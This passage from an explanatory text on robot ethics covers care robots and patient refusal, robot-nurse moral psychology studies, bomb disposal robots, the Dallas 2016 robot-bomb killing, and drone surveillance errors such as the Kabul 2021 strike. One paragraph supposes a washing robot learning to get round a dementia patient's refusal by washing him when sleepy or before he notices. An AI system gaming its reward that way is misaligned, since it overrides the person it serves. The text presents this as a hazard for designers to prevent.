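Gozalo, Sloane and colleagues then tried the training in six nursing homes in New York State. They trained a few staff in each home, who trained the rest. They observed 240 residents at the start, but only 116 remained through all three rounds. Among those 116, the share of bath time with any physical or verbal aggression or agitation fell from 21.2% to 17.3%. Most of the improvement was in verbal behaviour, and the fall in physical aggression alone was not significant. The effect was much smaller than in the original trial, which isn't surprising, since the second study included residents with less severe problems and relied on staff to pass on the training.

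The training did not change the residents' dementia, so at least some of their resistance must have been a response to how carers washed them. *The Bathing of Older Adults with Dementia* (Hoeffer, Barrick and colleagues, 2006) lists reasons a resident might resist, including pain, cold draughts, harsh sprays, fear of falling and being naked in front of strangers. It argues that carers should stop forcing people to bathe.

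A different washing product may not be enough to reduce resistance. *How does washing without water perform compared to the traditional bed bath*, a systematic review, cites a high-quality study in which residents resisted waterless washing as much as an ordinary bed bath. The wider evidence is weak. *What is the evidence for physical interventions* (2026) describes an earlier review of 19 studies on reducing resistance to care, all at high risk of bias.

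### When better technique becomes a way round "no"

Morris, McCloskey and colleagues object in *Clean, Pleasant, Governed* (2026) that the Bathing Without a Battle training video treats cleanliness as a fixed goal and refusal as a problem for staff to overcome. In one scene, a resident says she doesn't want a bath. The aide offers her a "wash up" instead, and she accepts. The narrator praises the aide's skill.

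The aide may have done the right thing, if the resident dreaded the bathtub but was happy to be washed with a flannel. But the new word may have got her to accept something she had just refused. Morris and colleagues worry that staff who have already decided that a wash will happen can mistake persuasion or coercion for good care. They don't oppose every wash that a person with dementia resists, and they don't claim to have a method for telling which refusals are genuine. They also note that critics have faulted the bathing trials for failing to obtain informed consent from people with dementia and to protect their privacy.

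Engineers could easily build the same mistake into a robot. If its reward function counts only clean skin, the man's push is an obstacle, and the robot may learn ways to get past it. It might learn to wash him when he is sleepy, or to start before he notices, because he resists less then. A carer could discover these tricks too, but she would probably know what was wrong with them. The engineers would need to design the reward function so that an unwashed but willing man scores higher than a clean man who fought throughout.

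### How people judge a nurse who overrides a refusal

In *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (2023), Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues examined whether people judge a robot nurse differently from a human one when it overrides a patient. They wrote a short story set in 2035, in which a patient under compulsory treatment refuses medicine. The chief physician has told the nurse that the patient must take it, but the nurse knows it isn't absolutely necessary. Depending on the version, the nurse is a woman called Lena or an advanced robot, and either forces the patient to take the medicine or disobeys the physician and leaves the patient alone.

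Each participant read one version and rated the nurse's behaviour on a seven-point scale for ten statements, such as whether it was morally right or inhumane. Later experiments added a detail to the story.

| Participants | Added detail | Robot's rating for using force, compared with the human's |
|---|---|---|
| 135 visitors to a Finnish library | None | 0.97 points lower |
| 981 people online | The nurse is competent, or keeps making mistakes | 0.58 points lower if competent, 0.68 if not |
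| 268 visitors to another library | The patient is unchanged the next day, or has died of a sudden illness | 0.56 points lower if unchanged, 0.70 if dead |
| 500 people online | The order comes from a human doctor, or from an AI | Significantly lower |

Participants generally preferred nurses who respected the refusal. They judged the robot more harshly than the human when it used force, but not consistently when it left the patient alone. They thought it better for an incompetent human nurse to obey the doctor, but made no such exception for an incompetent robot.

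The researchers also read the forced-medication story to 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97. Many were so troubled by the patient's loss of control that they forgot the nurse was a robot. When asked about a human nurse instead, some thought force would be worse, because she would know what she was doing. Others would rather have a human, because the patient could ask her for a reason or appeal to her empathy.

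These experiments are good evidence about what people think of a robot that overrides a patient. Random assignment makes it likely that the differences in ratings came from the differences between stories, and the main result held in both Finnish and English. But the published versions of the first story also use different verbs. Lena "decides" to use force, while the robot "calculates" that this is better, which may have made the robot sound colder.

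They also can't show how the man would react to a robot that tried to wash him, because participants judged somebody else's treatment from a few paragraphs and nobody touched them. Refusal is easy to support in the story because the medicine isn't essential, whereas the man's skin will get worse if he stays wet. Everyone in the story also understands that the patient is refusing, so the nurse never has to work out what a push means.

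### Recognising a refusal

A washing robot would first have to notice the refusal. It could listen for words such as "no" or "stop", use a camera to watch for a turned head or a raised hand, and use force sensors to measure resistance. A patient may give only one of these signals, or conflicting ones, such as swearing at the robot while holding out his arm to it.

People find these signals hard to classify too. Before the New York study, Gozalo and colleagues measured how well their trained observers agreed, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The score was 0.85 for grabbing the carer but only 0.27 for calling for help or protesting, partly because some observers recorded a protest where others recorded a yell. Engineers who train a robot on people's labels would have the same trouble, and the robot might learn to recognise a grab reliably but miss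 a quiet objection.

The robot would then have to tell a refusal from an involuntary movement, such as a spasm. Some people with dementia also develop *paratonia*, in which their muscles stiffen involuntarily when somebody else moves a limb. A force sensor might register much the same push in each case. Timing could help, since a refusal is more likely to begin as the cloth approaches and stop when it goes away. The person's voice or facial expression could help too. But a limb that stiffens on contact may also relax when the robot lets go, so even together, these clues would leave some doubt.

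Engineers can allow for this doubt by comparing the two possible mistakes. Suppose *p* is the probability that the push is a refusal, *R* is the harm of carrying on against a refusal, and *S* is the harm of stopping unnecessarily. The expected harm of carrying on is *pR*, and that of stopping is (1 − *p*)*S*. The robot should therefore stop when

*p* > *S* / (*S* + *R*)

If continuing after a refusal would be nine times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, the robot should stop whenever a refusal is at least 10% likely. Someone has to choose these numbers, and the calculation simplifies by treating a wrong as a quantity of harm. But it shows why a washing robot should stop even when it isn't sure the patient is refusing. Taking the cloth away for a minute does little harm, and it's usually sensible even if the patient is having a spasm instead.

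### What the robot does next

Of the washing robots described earlier, PrioriTouch comes closest to responding to an objection. Like the carer, it stops touching the person before working out what went wrong.

However, Madan and colleagues designed the robot to respond only to requests for more or less force, and it resumes washing without needing the user to agree. For the man who pushed the carer away, a pause like this would only interrupt the washing. A robot that respected his refusal would wait for some sign of assent before touching him again, and call a carer if none came.

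Even in a wash, stopping involves more than moving the arm away. The man may be naked, wet and soapy, so the robot would have to turn off the water, keep him warm and fetch someone to dry him. A towel bath would help, because he would already be under a warm towel if the wash stopped. But the towel would hide his skin from a robot such as RABBIT, which uses cameras to find soap and water.

If a robot could come back after a resident refused care, the care home would need to limit the number of attempts and have a person review the refusals. A carer who has tried three times gets tired or embarrassed and has other residents to see, but a robot could ask every ten minutes all day, until the resident gave in just to make it go away.

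### When stopping is dangerous

Suppose the man needs a robot to lift him into a wheelchair so that a carer can change the wet bed. He seems willing at first, but halfway across he starts pushing against the robot's arms. If the robot lets go, he falls. If it cuts power to its motors and locks its joints, he hangs in the air with two arms pressing into him until somebody comes. If it grips him more tightly, as AIREC's controller learned to do when random forces were applied to the simulated patient, it may stop him from falling, but it may also restrain him while he is frightened.

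The safest response depends on how far the lift has gone:

- **His weight is still on the mattress.** The robot can stop and slowly withdraw its arms.
- **He is just above the bed.** The robot can lower him back onto it.
- **He is between the bed and the chair.** The robot has to keep holding him and take him to whichever is safer to reach.
- **He is just above the chair.** Sitting him down is probably the quickest way to end the lift, although it puts him where he didn't want to go.

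If *S* in the formula stands for the harm of an immediate halt, it rises sharply once the patient is in the air. The robot should still respond to his refusal by giving up the original aim of the lift and looking for the quickest safe way to end it. AIREC, which replayed a recorded movement in its hardware trial, can't yet do this.

Carers would do better to discover a refusal while the lift is still easy to stop. The robot could pause once its arms are under the patient, before it takes his weight, while a carer tells him what is about to happen and watches his face. The robot could pause again a few centimetres above the mattress, where lowering him takes a second or two. Someone would still have to stay within reach for the rest of the lift, because the patient may change his mind after the last safe pause.

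A patient who refuses both the lift and the wash is still lying in a wet bed. The carer can put a dry pad under him if he allows it, check whether he is in pain, and try again when he is more awake. If his skin breaks down and he keeps refusing, the carer, her colleagues and someone who knows him well have to decide whether to wash him anyway and, if so, how to do it with the least force.

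## Bomb disposal robots

Unlike a lifting or washing robot, which has to touch the person it helps, a bomb disposal robot helps people by going where one of them would otherwise have to walk, ideally with nobody nearby. Armed forces call bomb disposal *explosive ordnance disposal*. It covers factory-made munitions, such as shells that failed to explode, and *improvised explosive devices* (IEDs), which are home-made bombs.

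*The Quiet Professional* (Carpenter, 2013), a doctoral study of US bomb disposal personnel, cites figures showing that IEDs caused over 70% of American combat casualties in Iraq in 2007 and about half of those in Afghanistan. In the first nine months of 2012 they also killed 340 Afghan civilians and injured 599. Attackers sometimes watch a disposal team at work and set off the bomb by remote control when it will do the most harm, or use it to draw the team within range of a sniper.

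### How a team deals with a bomb

Suppose somebody reports a suspicious bag by the gate of a clinic, on a busy street. The team's work goes roughly like this:

1. **Cordon.** Soldiers or police clear the street and keep people out.
2. **Approach.** From a control post at a safe distance, an operator drives the robot to the bag, steering by its cameras.
3. **Inspection.** The operator looks at the bag from several sides and may use the robot's arm to move it. There may be a second bomb nearby.
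4. **Action.** The operator breaks the bomb apart or blows it up where it lies.
5. **Confirmation.** The team waits in case of a delayed explosion and checks the result by camera. Then one person walks up to make sure.

To separate a bomb's parts before it can explode, the robot fires a *disruptor*, a short barrel that shoots water or a solid projectile into the device. The United Nations' (2018) standards for disposal teams in its missions make disruption the primary option. The *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide* from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), which advises organisations that clear explosives after wars, instead favours destroying the bomb in place with another explosive charge, so that nothing hazardous is left.

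GICHD's readers often work where the fighting has stopped, while the UN standards are for places where it may be continuing and a convoy may need the road. Deliberately detonating the bomb beside the clinic would get rid of it but could bring down a wall. Disruption might save the wall and leave parts that help investigators find the bomb-maker. However, GICHD warns that firing a disruptor may set off the device, so the team has to prepare for the full explosion in either case.

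The United Nations allows operators to work on a bomb by hand only as a last resort, and lets only one person at a time into the danger area. GICHD advises against neutralising devices by hand at all. Without a robot, an operator can walk up to the device, attach a hook and line, then go back and pull it from a distance.

A robot also saves time. Without one, people have to wait after each action before they can safely approach. A robot can take several actions in a row, so people wait only once before somebody goes to confirm the result. But GICHD says that even the most sophisticated robot usually can't do everything remotely when clearing a vehicle, and that humanitarian teams may not have one.

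### From the Wheelbarrow to the T7

The British Army introduced the Wheelbarrow in 1972, after bombs in Northern Ireland had killed several of its disposal officers. Peter Miller, the officer who invented it, started from the chassis of an electric wheelbarrow. He originally planned to hook the machine onto a suspected car bomb so that soldiers could tow the car away. Later versions carried cameras and a disruptor.

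American forces began using PackBot, made by iRobot, in Afghanistan in 2002. PackBot and its main rival, TALON, both ran on tracks, carried an arm and cameras, and fitted in a military vehicle. By iRobot's count, more than 2,000 PackBots had gone to Iraq and Afghanistan by the early 2010s, and TALON's makers had also delivered thousands. One Army team leader told Carpenter that the robot his colleagues used at the start of the Iraq war was too slow and bulky. He said the models that arrived around 2004 did "the bare minimum" for most incidents, and he was glad to have them.

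The bomb disposal robots in use in the mid-2020s still resemble earlier models. The US Army has Centaur, a tracked robot of about 75 kg. The British Army has replaced the Wheelbarrow with the T7, whose hand controller pushes back when the robot's gripper meets resistance, so the operator can feel how hard it is pulling.

Bomb disposal robots are still mostly teleoperated. On some models, software can fold the arm into a stored position, turn the robot upright after a fall, or drive it back along its own track until the radio signal returns. These functions spare the operator some fiddly driving, but a trained person still decides what to move, cut or fire at.

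Apart from caution, a good reason for that is that the United Nations standards treat every IED task as unique and conclude that definitive rules are impossible. They call for procedures that encourage critical thinking and warn against fixed drills. The bag by the clinic, for example, might contain a kind of bomb that no one has seen before, and its maker may have designed it to make the usual response dangerous. Particularists take much the same view of rules in moral judgment, and engineers who wanted to automate the choice of method would face both the technical and the moral version of the problem.

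### Why this looks like the easiest case

*A Literature Review on New Robotics* (Royakkers and van Est, 2015) observes that society accepts robots for dull, dangerous and dirty industrial jobs, and asks how far people want to go beyond that. Bomb disposal is one of the most dangerous jobs. A 26-year-old Army sergeant told Carpenter, "The reason why we're using robots is because they're expendable."

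The objections to care robots mostly don't apply to bomb disposal robots. A patient may value the touch of a nurse's hands during a lift, but nobody values an operator's walk to a bomb for its own sake. In Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe's terms, bomb disposal is almost entirely goal-directed, much like collecting urine samples.

So the decision to send a robot is easy, but people still have to make several other hard decisions, with or without a robot.

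The United Nations standards forbid any action on a bomb until the cordon and evacuation are in place or, where evacuation is impossible, until the team has taken protective measures. The clinic by the gate may have a patient on a ventilator who could die if moved but would be near a possible explosion if left there. A robot lowers the risk to the operator but not to the patient. It could even increase the patient's risk if the team, safe behind its cordon, becomes more willing to try a method that might set off the bomb.

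The standards list four aims: preserving life, preserving property, getting life back to normal, and collecting the bomb's components. Preserving life "takes precedence over all else", but the same passage adds that the priority of each aim can vary with the operational context. The standards also let teams shorten the waiting periods in extreme situations. These provisions are hard to reconcile, but in practice they let a commander accept more danger to an operator in order to open a road. A robot makes this necessary less often.

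The US Army has traditionally sorted bomb disposal incidents into four categories, from A, a grave and immediate threat, to D, no present threat. Commanders also rank what the bombs endanger, so an ammunition store might come ahead of a fuel depot. That ranking serves the military operation. A shell in a village well may wait for weeks, even if it matters more to the villagers than anything ranked above it. For category A, Army training material has called for prompt action regardless of the risk to the team's lives. If the team has a working robot, it can make that instruction much less cruel.

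Carpenter's interviewees repeatedly complained about radio failures. One operator described losing contact for two or three seconds and no longer knowing which way the robot was facing. Another had seen robots start spinning in circles for no reason he could find. If a robot gets stuck or permanently loses its connection, someone may have to walk out and fetch it, even though the robot was sent to keep people from having to make that walk.

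Disposal teams can disrupt their own robots' radio signals. NATO's bomb disposal doctrine, *AJP-3.18*, notes that operators may use jammers against IEDs. A jammer that blocks the signal to a bomb's trigger can also block the signal to a robot unless the team keeps the frequencies apart. Controlling the robot through a cable avoids this problem, but the cable can snag.

Engineers have to decide in advance what the robot will do if it loses its signal. Stopping is sensible if the robot is still on its way to the bag, but if it is carrying the bomb past the clinic, stopping leaves the bomb beside the building. Engineers face the same difficulty with a lifting robot that is holding a patient in the air.

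### Operators and their robots

Journalists had reported that soldiers grew attached to their robots, and Carpenter wanted to know whether this was true and whether it affected their work. If an operator hesitates to risk a robot he is fond of, a person may take the risk instead.

She interviewed 23 people, 22 men and one woman, aged 22 to 49. Fifteen were from the Army, five from the Air Force, two from the Navy and one from the Marine Corps. They had served for an average of 13 years. Each filled in a questionnaire and then talked to her about training, teammates and robots.

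Every operator interviewed defined a robot using a word like "tool", "device" or "machine". Many then told stories that fit this definition poorly. A sergeant called his TALON Elly and coaxed it with "C'mon honey" while it pulled a bomb apart. A team that slept in its truck for most of the week named its robot Danielle, so that the youngest member would have "a woman to cuddle with at night". When Danielle was blown up, the team voted on a name for the replacement. After another robot was destroyed, someone put up a sign outside the base that read "Why did you kill me? Why?" and gave the name of the robot's operator.

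Carpenter found that people spoke of their robots as an extension of themselves, as a pet or mascot, or as something like another person. One Marine said you could recognise the operator's attitude from the way the robot moved. Whether a team named its robot seemed to depend on how long they had spent with it and, in one man's experience, on how young the team was. The interviewees joked a good deal about all this, and they knew that they were talking about machines.

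Affection was not the only feeling, or necessarily the main one. An Army sergeant said that if his team felt anything towards the robot, it was anger and frustration, because it kept breaking. A Navy senior chief who had lost a robot said he was angry that someone had blown it up, and uneasy because he was now a step closer to having to get out of the truck himself. He was also a little melancholy ("Poor little fella," he said), but mostly glad that it was the robot and not his team.

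The operators said that none of this changed what they did, though the sergeant with Elly answered "yes and no". He would much rather lose a robot than a person, and he had spares. But each robot has its quirks, and after four months with one he didn't want to learn another. This is a sound practical reason to protect a robot, since an operator who knows the controls is less likely to knock something over next to a bomb.

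This is fairly weak evidence that attachment makes no difference. It comes from a small group of people describing their own past decisions, in a profession where putting teammates first is a point of pride. A few seconds' hesitation would be easy to forget or miss. Carpenter says that she learned more about feelings than about effects on decisions, and that her findings can't represent bomb disposal personnel in general. The university's announcement reported the soldiers' denials under the headline *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*. "Could" is fair as a question for further research, but the interviews don't show that attachment does affect outcomes.

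The attachment may also do some good. A reservist who called his robot Fido looked after it like a team member, keeping it clean, charged and safely stowed. He also knew that if something happened to Fido, "it was your turn". In an interview called *The Professor of Robot Love*, published by the Center for the Study of the Drone, Carpenter says it is very normal to have such feelings towards a machine that people look after every day and rely on for their safety.

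Carpenter compares the robots with military working dogs, which the US armed forces also classed as equipment when she wrote. This annoyed the dogs' handlers, with good reason, because dogs, unlike TALON robots, can suffer. Risking a person to rescue a robot would be a mistake unless the team needed the robot to protect somebody else. Carpenter worries that designers may give disposal robots more human or animal features, which could make that mistake easier to make.

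### Dallas, July 2016

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, shot and killed five police officers after a protest march in Dallas. According to DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016), he also wounded nine officers and two civilians. Police cornered him in a community college and negotiated with him by telephone for several hours. Then they sent in a bomb disposal robot carrying about a pound (450 g) of C4, a military explosive, and detonated the explosive near him, killing him. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *No charges for Dallas officers who killed sniper during rally* (2018) calls this a first for an American police department.

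In *Dallas Police Records on Robot Bomb*, a request for the police files, Silverman (2016) identifies the Dallas police robot as a Remotec Andros, a model line that bomb squads already used. It had very little autonomy. Officers chose the target, the explosive and the timing, so the robot had no moral role, even though the situation was one of the gravest morally salient situations possible.

KFYO's *Grand Jury Clears Dallas Police in 2016 Sniper Shooting* reports that David Brown, then the police chief, said he used the robot because negotiations had failed. He told journalists that Johnson had "already killed us in a grave way". The case for his decision starts from the law on deadly force. If officers could lawfully have shot Johnson to stop him killing anyone else, it is hard to see why they had to walk into his line of fire to do it. The robot achieved the same result with less danger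 to them, which is also the usual argument for using robots in bomb disposal.

But the argument changes when the danger comes from a person. Police may normally kill someone only to stop an imminent threat to life, and an officer facing a gun in a corridor often has only a second or two to decide. Officers who send a robot are behind cover and may be able to wait for hours, which weakens one of the usual reasons for killing. Johnson could still have been a threat to others, particularly if he had tried to break out, and police said he claimed to have planted bombs. Whether a longer wait was reasonable depends on how the negotiations were going and where he could have fired.

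If the man drops his gun at the last moment, a marksman can hold fire, but an officer with a detonator can do so only if the robot's camera shows it. The blast will also damage whatever or whoever is on the other side of the wall. Police use these robots to carry telephones to people who have barricaded themselves in, and in later standoffs someone who remembers the killing in Dallas may not let one through the door.

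Civil liberties advocates worried about the precedent, DW reported. In January 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers. CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* quotes the prosecutor as saying that all police shootings have to go before a grand jury, so the hearing was not a sign of suspicion. The decision did not settle the concern about precedent, because a grand jury decides whether there is enough evidence to charge someone with a crime, and a lawful killing can still be a bad model for other police forces.

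The public also lacked the evidence to judge Brown's case. KERA News (2018) reported that ballistic reports and transcripts of the negotiations were still being withheld. His case depends heavily on the claim that talking had failed, and the transcripts are the best evidence for or against that claim.

### San Francisco changes its mind

Unlike Dallas, which had improvised, San Francisco tried to write a rule beforehand, because a California law required local governments to approve policies for their police forces' military equipment. On 29 November 2022 the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 for a policy that let police use robots to kill. The policy allowed this only when members of the public or officers were at imminent risk of death and no other option was good enough, and only a few senior officers could authorise it. The police said they had no plans to put guns on robots but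 might fit them with explosives.

Supporters had mass shootings in mind. Opponents saw the lethal use of robots as another step towards a militarised police force, and expected it to harm poor and minority residents. After a week of protests, the board voted on 6 December to forbid such use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

Supporters and opponents of a written policy could both claim to be restraining the police. A policy sets out who may give the order and when, while in Dallas the chief had to work that out during a siege. But once a force has a policy, it will probably buy equipment and train people to match, and an act that seemed extraordinary in 2016 becomes an option listed in the policy. Robot autonomy was barely an issue. A person would have controlled the robots in San Francisco's plan throughout, and the US policy on autonomy in weapons applies to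 the armed forces, not the police.

### Robots that carry wounded soldiers

Soldiers who go to fetch a wounded comrade often get shot themselves, so the argument for sending a robot is the same as for bomb disposal. Unlike a bomb disposal robot, though, a rescue robot has to bring a person back.

With Army funding, the American company Vecna Robotics built a prototype casualty-rescue robot in the 2000s called BEAR (Battlefield Extraction-Assist Robot). It had a humanoid upper body on tracked legs and was meant to slide its arms under a wounded soldier, lift him and carry him out of danger. Vecna gave it a teddy bear's face to reassure the wounded, years before RIKEN did much the same with ROBEAR. BEAR could lift around 225 kg, far more than the hospital robots, but it never entered regular service.

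Ukrainian forces use much simpler machines. These are low, remotely driven vehicles with wheels or tracks and a flat bed or an armoured box. They became important because small drones now attack anything that moves near the front, including ambulances. In November 2025 Ukraine's 1st Separate Medical Battalion described rescuing a wounded soldier who had been cut off for 33 days. After six failed attempts, an armoured ground robot called MAUL reached him and drove him out in a round trip of nearly six hours, even though a mine had damaged one of its wheels. The account comes from the battalion itself, which has every reason to publicise its successes, and does not include how often such trips fail.

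These vehicles don't lift the wounded, which was the part of the job that interested BEAR's engineers. A wounded soldier has to climb aboard or have his comrades load him, so one who is alone and unconscious can't be evacuated this way. The robot also can't tighten a tourniquet that slips or clear a blocked airway. A commander who sends one is choosing a journey without a medic over a longer wait for a medic who may never arrive, and either choice could be fatal for a man who is bleeding heavily.

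The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that do only medical work, but many of Ukraine's ground robots carry ammunition and food to the front and bring casualties back. A vehicle used for both doesn't easily qualify for that protection, even on the return trip. An army could reserve some robots for the wounded and mark them, but it would then make fewer supply runs, and drone pilots might still ignore the marking.

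If the radio link breaks on the way back, the casualty is left strapped to a stationary vehicle in the open. The operator can try to reconnect through another drone overhead, or send a second robot. If neither works, the nearest soldiers have to decide whether to go out and get him.

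## Robots that gather military intelligence

Armed forces use flying and ground robots for *intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance*. In 2002, American soldiers sent PackBots into Afghan caves to see what was inside. A large drone can circle above a town for most of a day while its crew operates it from another continent. But a drone that helps soldiers find a stranded rescue robot can also help the enemy find it.

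A surveillance robot can contribute to the deaths of the people it records without touching them, because other people act on its recordings. Watching someone may also wrong them, even if nobody acts on the recordings.

### From the camera to the missile

Between the recording and a strike, the work usually goes like this:

1. **Recording.** The crew sends the drone to an area and points its camera.
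2. **Labelling.** An analyst or a program turns the picture into words, such as "adult male", "white car" or "package".
3. **Interpretation.** Analysts combine the labels with other intelligence, such as intercepted calls or an informant's tip, and judge who the man is and what he is doing.
4. **Decision.** A commander chooses whether to go on watching, send soldiers or order a strike.
5. **Action.** An aircraft or a patrol carries out the order.

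Software can keep the drone on its circuit, so the flight often counts as "supervised" on the four-step scale of autonomy. People have traditionally done everything that requires judgment, so the robot has no moral role.

An analyst's doubts tend to get lost before a report reaches the commander. The analyst may be barely sure that a blurred shape is a "package", but the commander might hear only the word. A nurse who misreads a patient often finds out within seconds, when the patient speaks or pulls away, but a man watched by a drone can't correct the analysts because he doesn't know what they have called his luggage.

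Drone surveillance can also protect people. A crew that follows a suspect for hours can wait until he is away from his family, or discover that he is harmless. Without a drone, the commander might have to act on a tip alone or send soldiers to his home.

Surveillance itself can do harm, however. *Living Under Drones* (2012), a report by law clinics at Stanford and New York University, describes interviews with people in north-west Pakistan, where American drones had circled for years. Some people avoided gathering in groups, even for funerals, and some kept their children home from school. They feared missiles more than cameras, so the interviews can't show how much an unarmed drone would trouble people. But someone on the ground usually can't tell whether a drone is armed. A drone may also film a family in a walled courtyard where they thought nobody could see them. Unlike a patient filmed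 by a washing robot, the family has no nurse to ask about the recording.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans. Three days later, American forces expected another attack, and their intelligence pointed to a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city.

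A strike cell in Qatar singled out a Corolla driven by Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for the American aid organisation Nutrition and Education International. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* reports that the cell wrongly identified him as a potential threat and followed his car through Kabul. The aerial surveillance lasted eight hours, according to The Intercept (2021).

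The New York Times later reconstructed Ahmadi's day from security cameras and interviews with his colleagues, and the military revised its own account of the explosion. Ordinary events had looked suspicious from the air:

| What people saw from the air | What they took it to mean | What it probably was |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmadi stopped at a house | He was visiting a militants' hideout | He was collecting a laptop from his employer's local director |
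| He and other men loaded heavy containers into the car | They were loading explosives | They were loading water for his household |
| A second blast seemed to follow the strike | The car had contained explosives | Gas had caught fire |

Late that afternoon, a drone fired a missile at the car in the courtyard of Ahmadi's home. CIVIC, an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, lists the ten people the missile killed. They were Ahmadi, his cousin Naser (30), three of Ahmadi's children, Zamir (20), Faisal (16) and Farzad (10), and five younger children: Arwin (7), Benyamin (6), Malika (3), Somaya (3) and Hayat (2).

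In the days after the strike, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called it "a righteous strike". Coffee or Die reported that he described it as a "horrible tragedy" on 17 September.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, then reviewed the strike. His team interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 directly involved in it. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that he found no violation of law and blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him describing an "aggregate process breakdown" that involved many people. He also found that the video showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch, though according to CBS News, nobody noticed the child at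 the time.

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to treat new evidence as support for what one already believes. A rule from probability theory shows how it can mislead a team that watches someone for hours:

new odds that he is a bomber = old odds × (chance of seeing this if he is a bomber ÷ chance of seeing it if he isn't)

Suppose an aid worker is just as likely as a bomber to load containers into a car. Seeing a driver do this should then leave the odds that the driver is a bomber unchanged. A team that already suspects the driver may consider only how likely a bomber would be to act this way. After eight hours of watching stops, parcels and passengers, the team can become much more confident in its suspicion without having learned anything. The roboticist Ronald Arkin includes this tendency among his reasons for wanting ethical military robots.

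In Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, Said expresses some sympathy for the strike cell, pointing out that he had weeks to review the data while the team had to decide within hours. If the driver had been a bomber, waiting could have let him reach a crowd. But this risk doesn't make weak evidence stronger, and the greater the possible harm from a mistake, the more it matters that somebody looks for signs that the driver is innocent.

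The Post Millennial reports that the review recommended doing more to prevent confirmation bias. One way would be to assign a separate analyst to argue that the target is a civilian. That analyst would need to see the video without the rest of the team's labels and have the authority to delay the strike.

The public can't fully check Said's conclusions, because the military classified his report and released only a one-page summary. He was outside the strike's chain of command, but he was a general judging other members of the armed forces. In December 2021 the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone. If the failure was spread across many people, perhaps no individual deserved punishment, but Ahmadi's relatives could fairly ask who was responsible for the system those people worked in.

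### Uruzgan, February 2010

An earlier strike went wrong at a different point. Before dawn on 21 February 2010, American forces noticed three vehicles in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province, where a special forces team was operating. A drone crew in Nevada followed the vehicles for several hours, while analysts in Florida watched the drone's video. The team's commander concluded that the people in the vehicles were preparing to attack. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles and killed as many as 23 civilians.

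Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated for the US military, found that the drone crew's reporting had been "inaccurate and unprofessional" and that the crew had ignored or played down information that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also blamed command posts for failing to pass evidence and analysis to the ground commander. The analysts in Florida had reported seeing children, but the crew doubted this. The description later changed to "adolescents", which made the passengers sound more like possible fighters.

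In Kabul, a program that drew attention to the child in the video might have stopped the strike. In Uruzgan, people had already reported seeing children and were not believed, so a program's detection might have been doubted too. Better cameras and software can help people notice things, but a commander also needs a crew that passes on unwelcome information without softening it.

### When software chooses what the analyst sees

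Drones record far more video than analysts can watch. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to address this, starting with software that finds people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Such software is usually a neural network trained on images that people have labelled. It draws a box round each object it detects, labels the object and estimates how likely the label is to be right. Analysts can then concentrate on the parts of the video that show the objects of most interest to them.

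Automated analysis of surveillance footage could make military intelligence gathering more careful. An analyst seven hours into a shift may miss a child who crosses a courtyard in a few seconds, while a program examines every frame in the same way. The program can also search hours of old footage for a car, which might reveal that its driver makes the same harmless trip every day.

The program also affects which mistakes people can catch. An analyst can look at an object the program has labeled a rifle and decide that it is a shovel. But if the program fails to flag a clip and nobody watches it, the analyst has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. A military unit would have to check a random sample of unflagged footage to find out how often this happens.

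Engineers also choose which categories a program detects, and one trained to find only vehicles and weapons won't flag children. The baseline reward for AIREC had a similar gap. If a targeting team searches only for signs of a threat, the results will make the threat look more certain.

A label on the screen can also influence the people who are supposed to check it. If three analysts agree about a car that the software has already marked as suspicious, their opinions aren't independent. At least one of them has to see the footage without the mark to give an independent opinion.

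Few public figures show how well the software works. In February 2024, Bloomberg reported that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%, and that snow could reduce Maven's rate to about 30%. The software has probably improved since. But a tank is large and has a distinctive shape, whereas "bomber" describes what a person intends to do, so even a program that recognised every car in Kabul perfectly couldn't have detected what Ahmadi intended.

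### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when its targets are rare. In an invented example, a program examines 100,000 cars in a city, 10 of which carry bombs. It flags 90% of the cars with bombs and 1% of the others, which comes to 9 cars with bombs and about 1,000 without.

| | Cars with bombs | Cars without bombs |
|---|---|---|
| In the city | 10 | 99,990 |
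| Flagged by the program | 9 | About 1,000 |

The chance that a flagged car carries a bomb is

9 ÷ (9 + 1,000) = about 0.9%

So more than 99% of the alarms are false, although the program wrongly flags only one harmless car in a hundred. An officer who hears that the program has a "1% false-alarm rate" could easily think that a flagged car is 99% likely to contain a bomb. The program has also missed one of the ten bombs.

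A second check helps a great deal if it is independent. Suppose an analyst examines the flagged cars using different evidence and makes errors at the same rates as the program. About 8 cars with bombs and 10 without would still be flagged, which raises the chance that a flagged car has a bomb to about 45%. If the analyst instead looks at the same blurred picture and tends to trust the program, most of the thousand false alarms could remain.

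By narrowing the search, a tip can also make a flag more likely to be right. If an informant correctly reports that one of 100 white cars carries a bomb, a flag on one of those cars is right about half the time. If the informant is wrong and none of the cars carries a bomb, every flag is false, however accurate the program is.

The program is still useful because it has cut the number of cars that need a closer look from 100,000 to about 1,000, which may make an impossible job feasible, though still long. But a flag only means that a car should be checked again, and a commander who fires because a car was flagged will nearly always kill the wrong people.

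### Automated analysis in 2026

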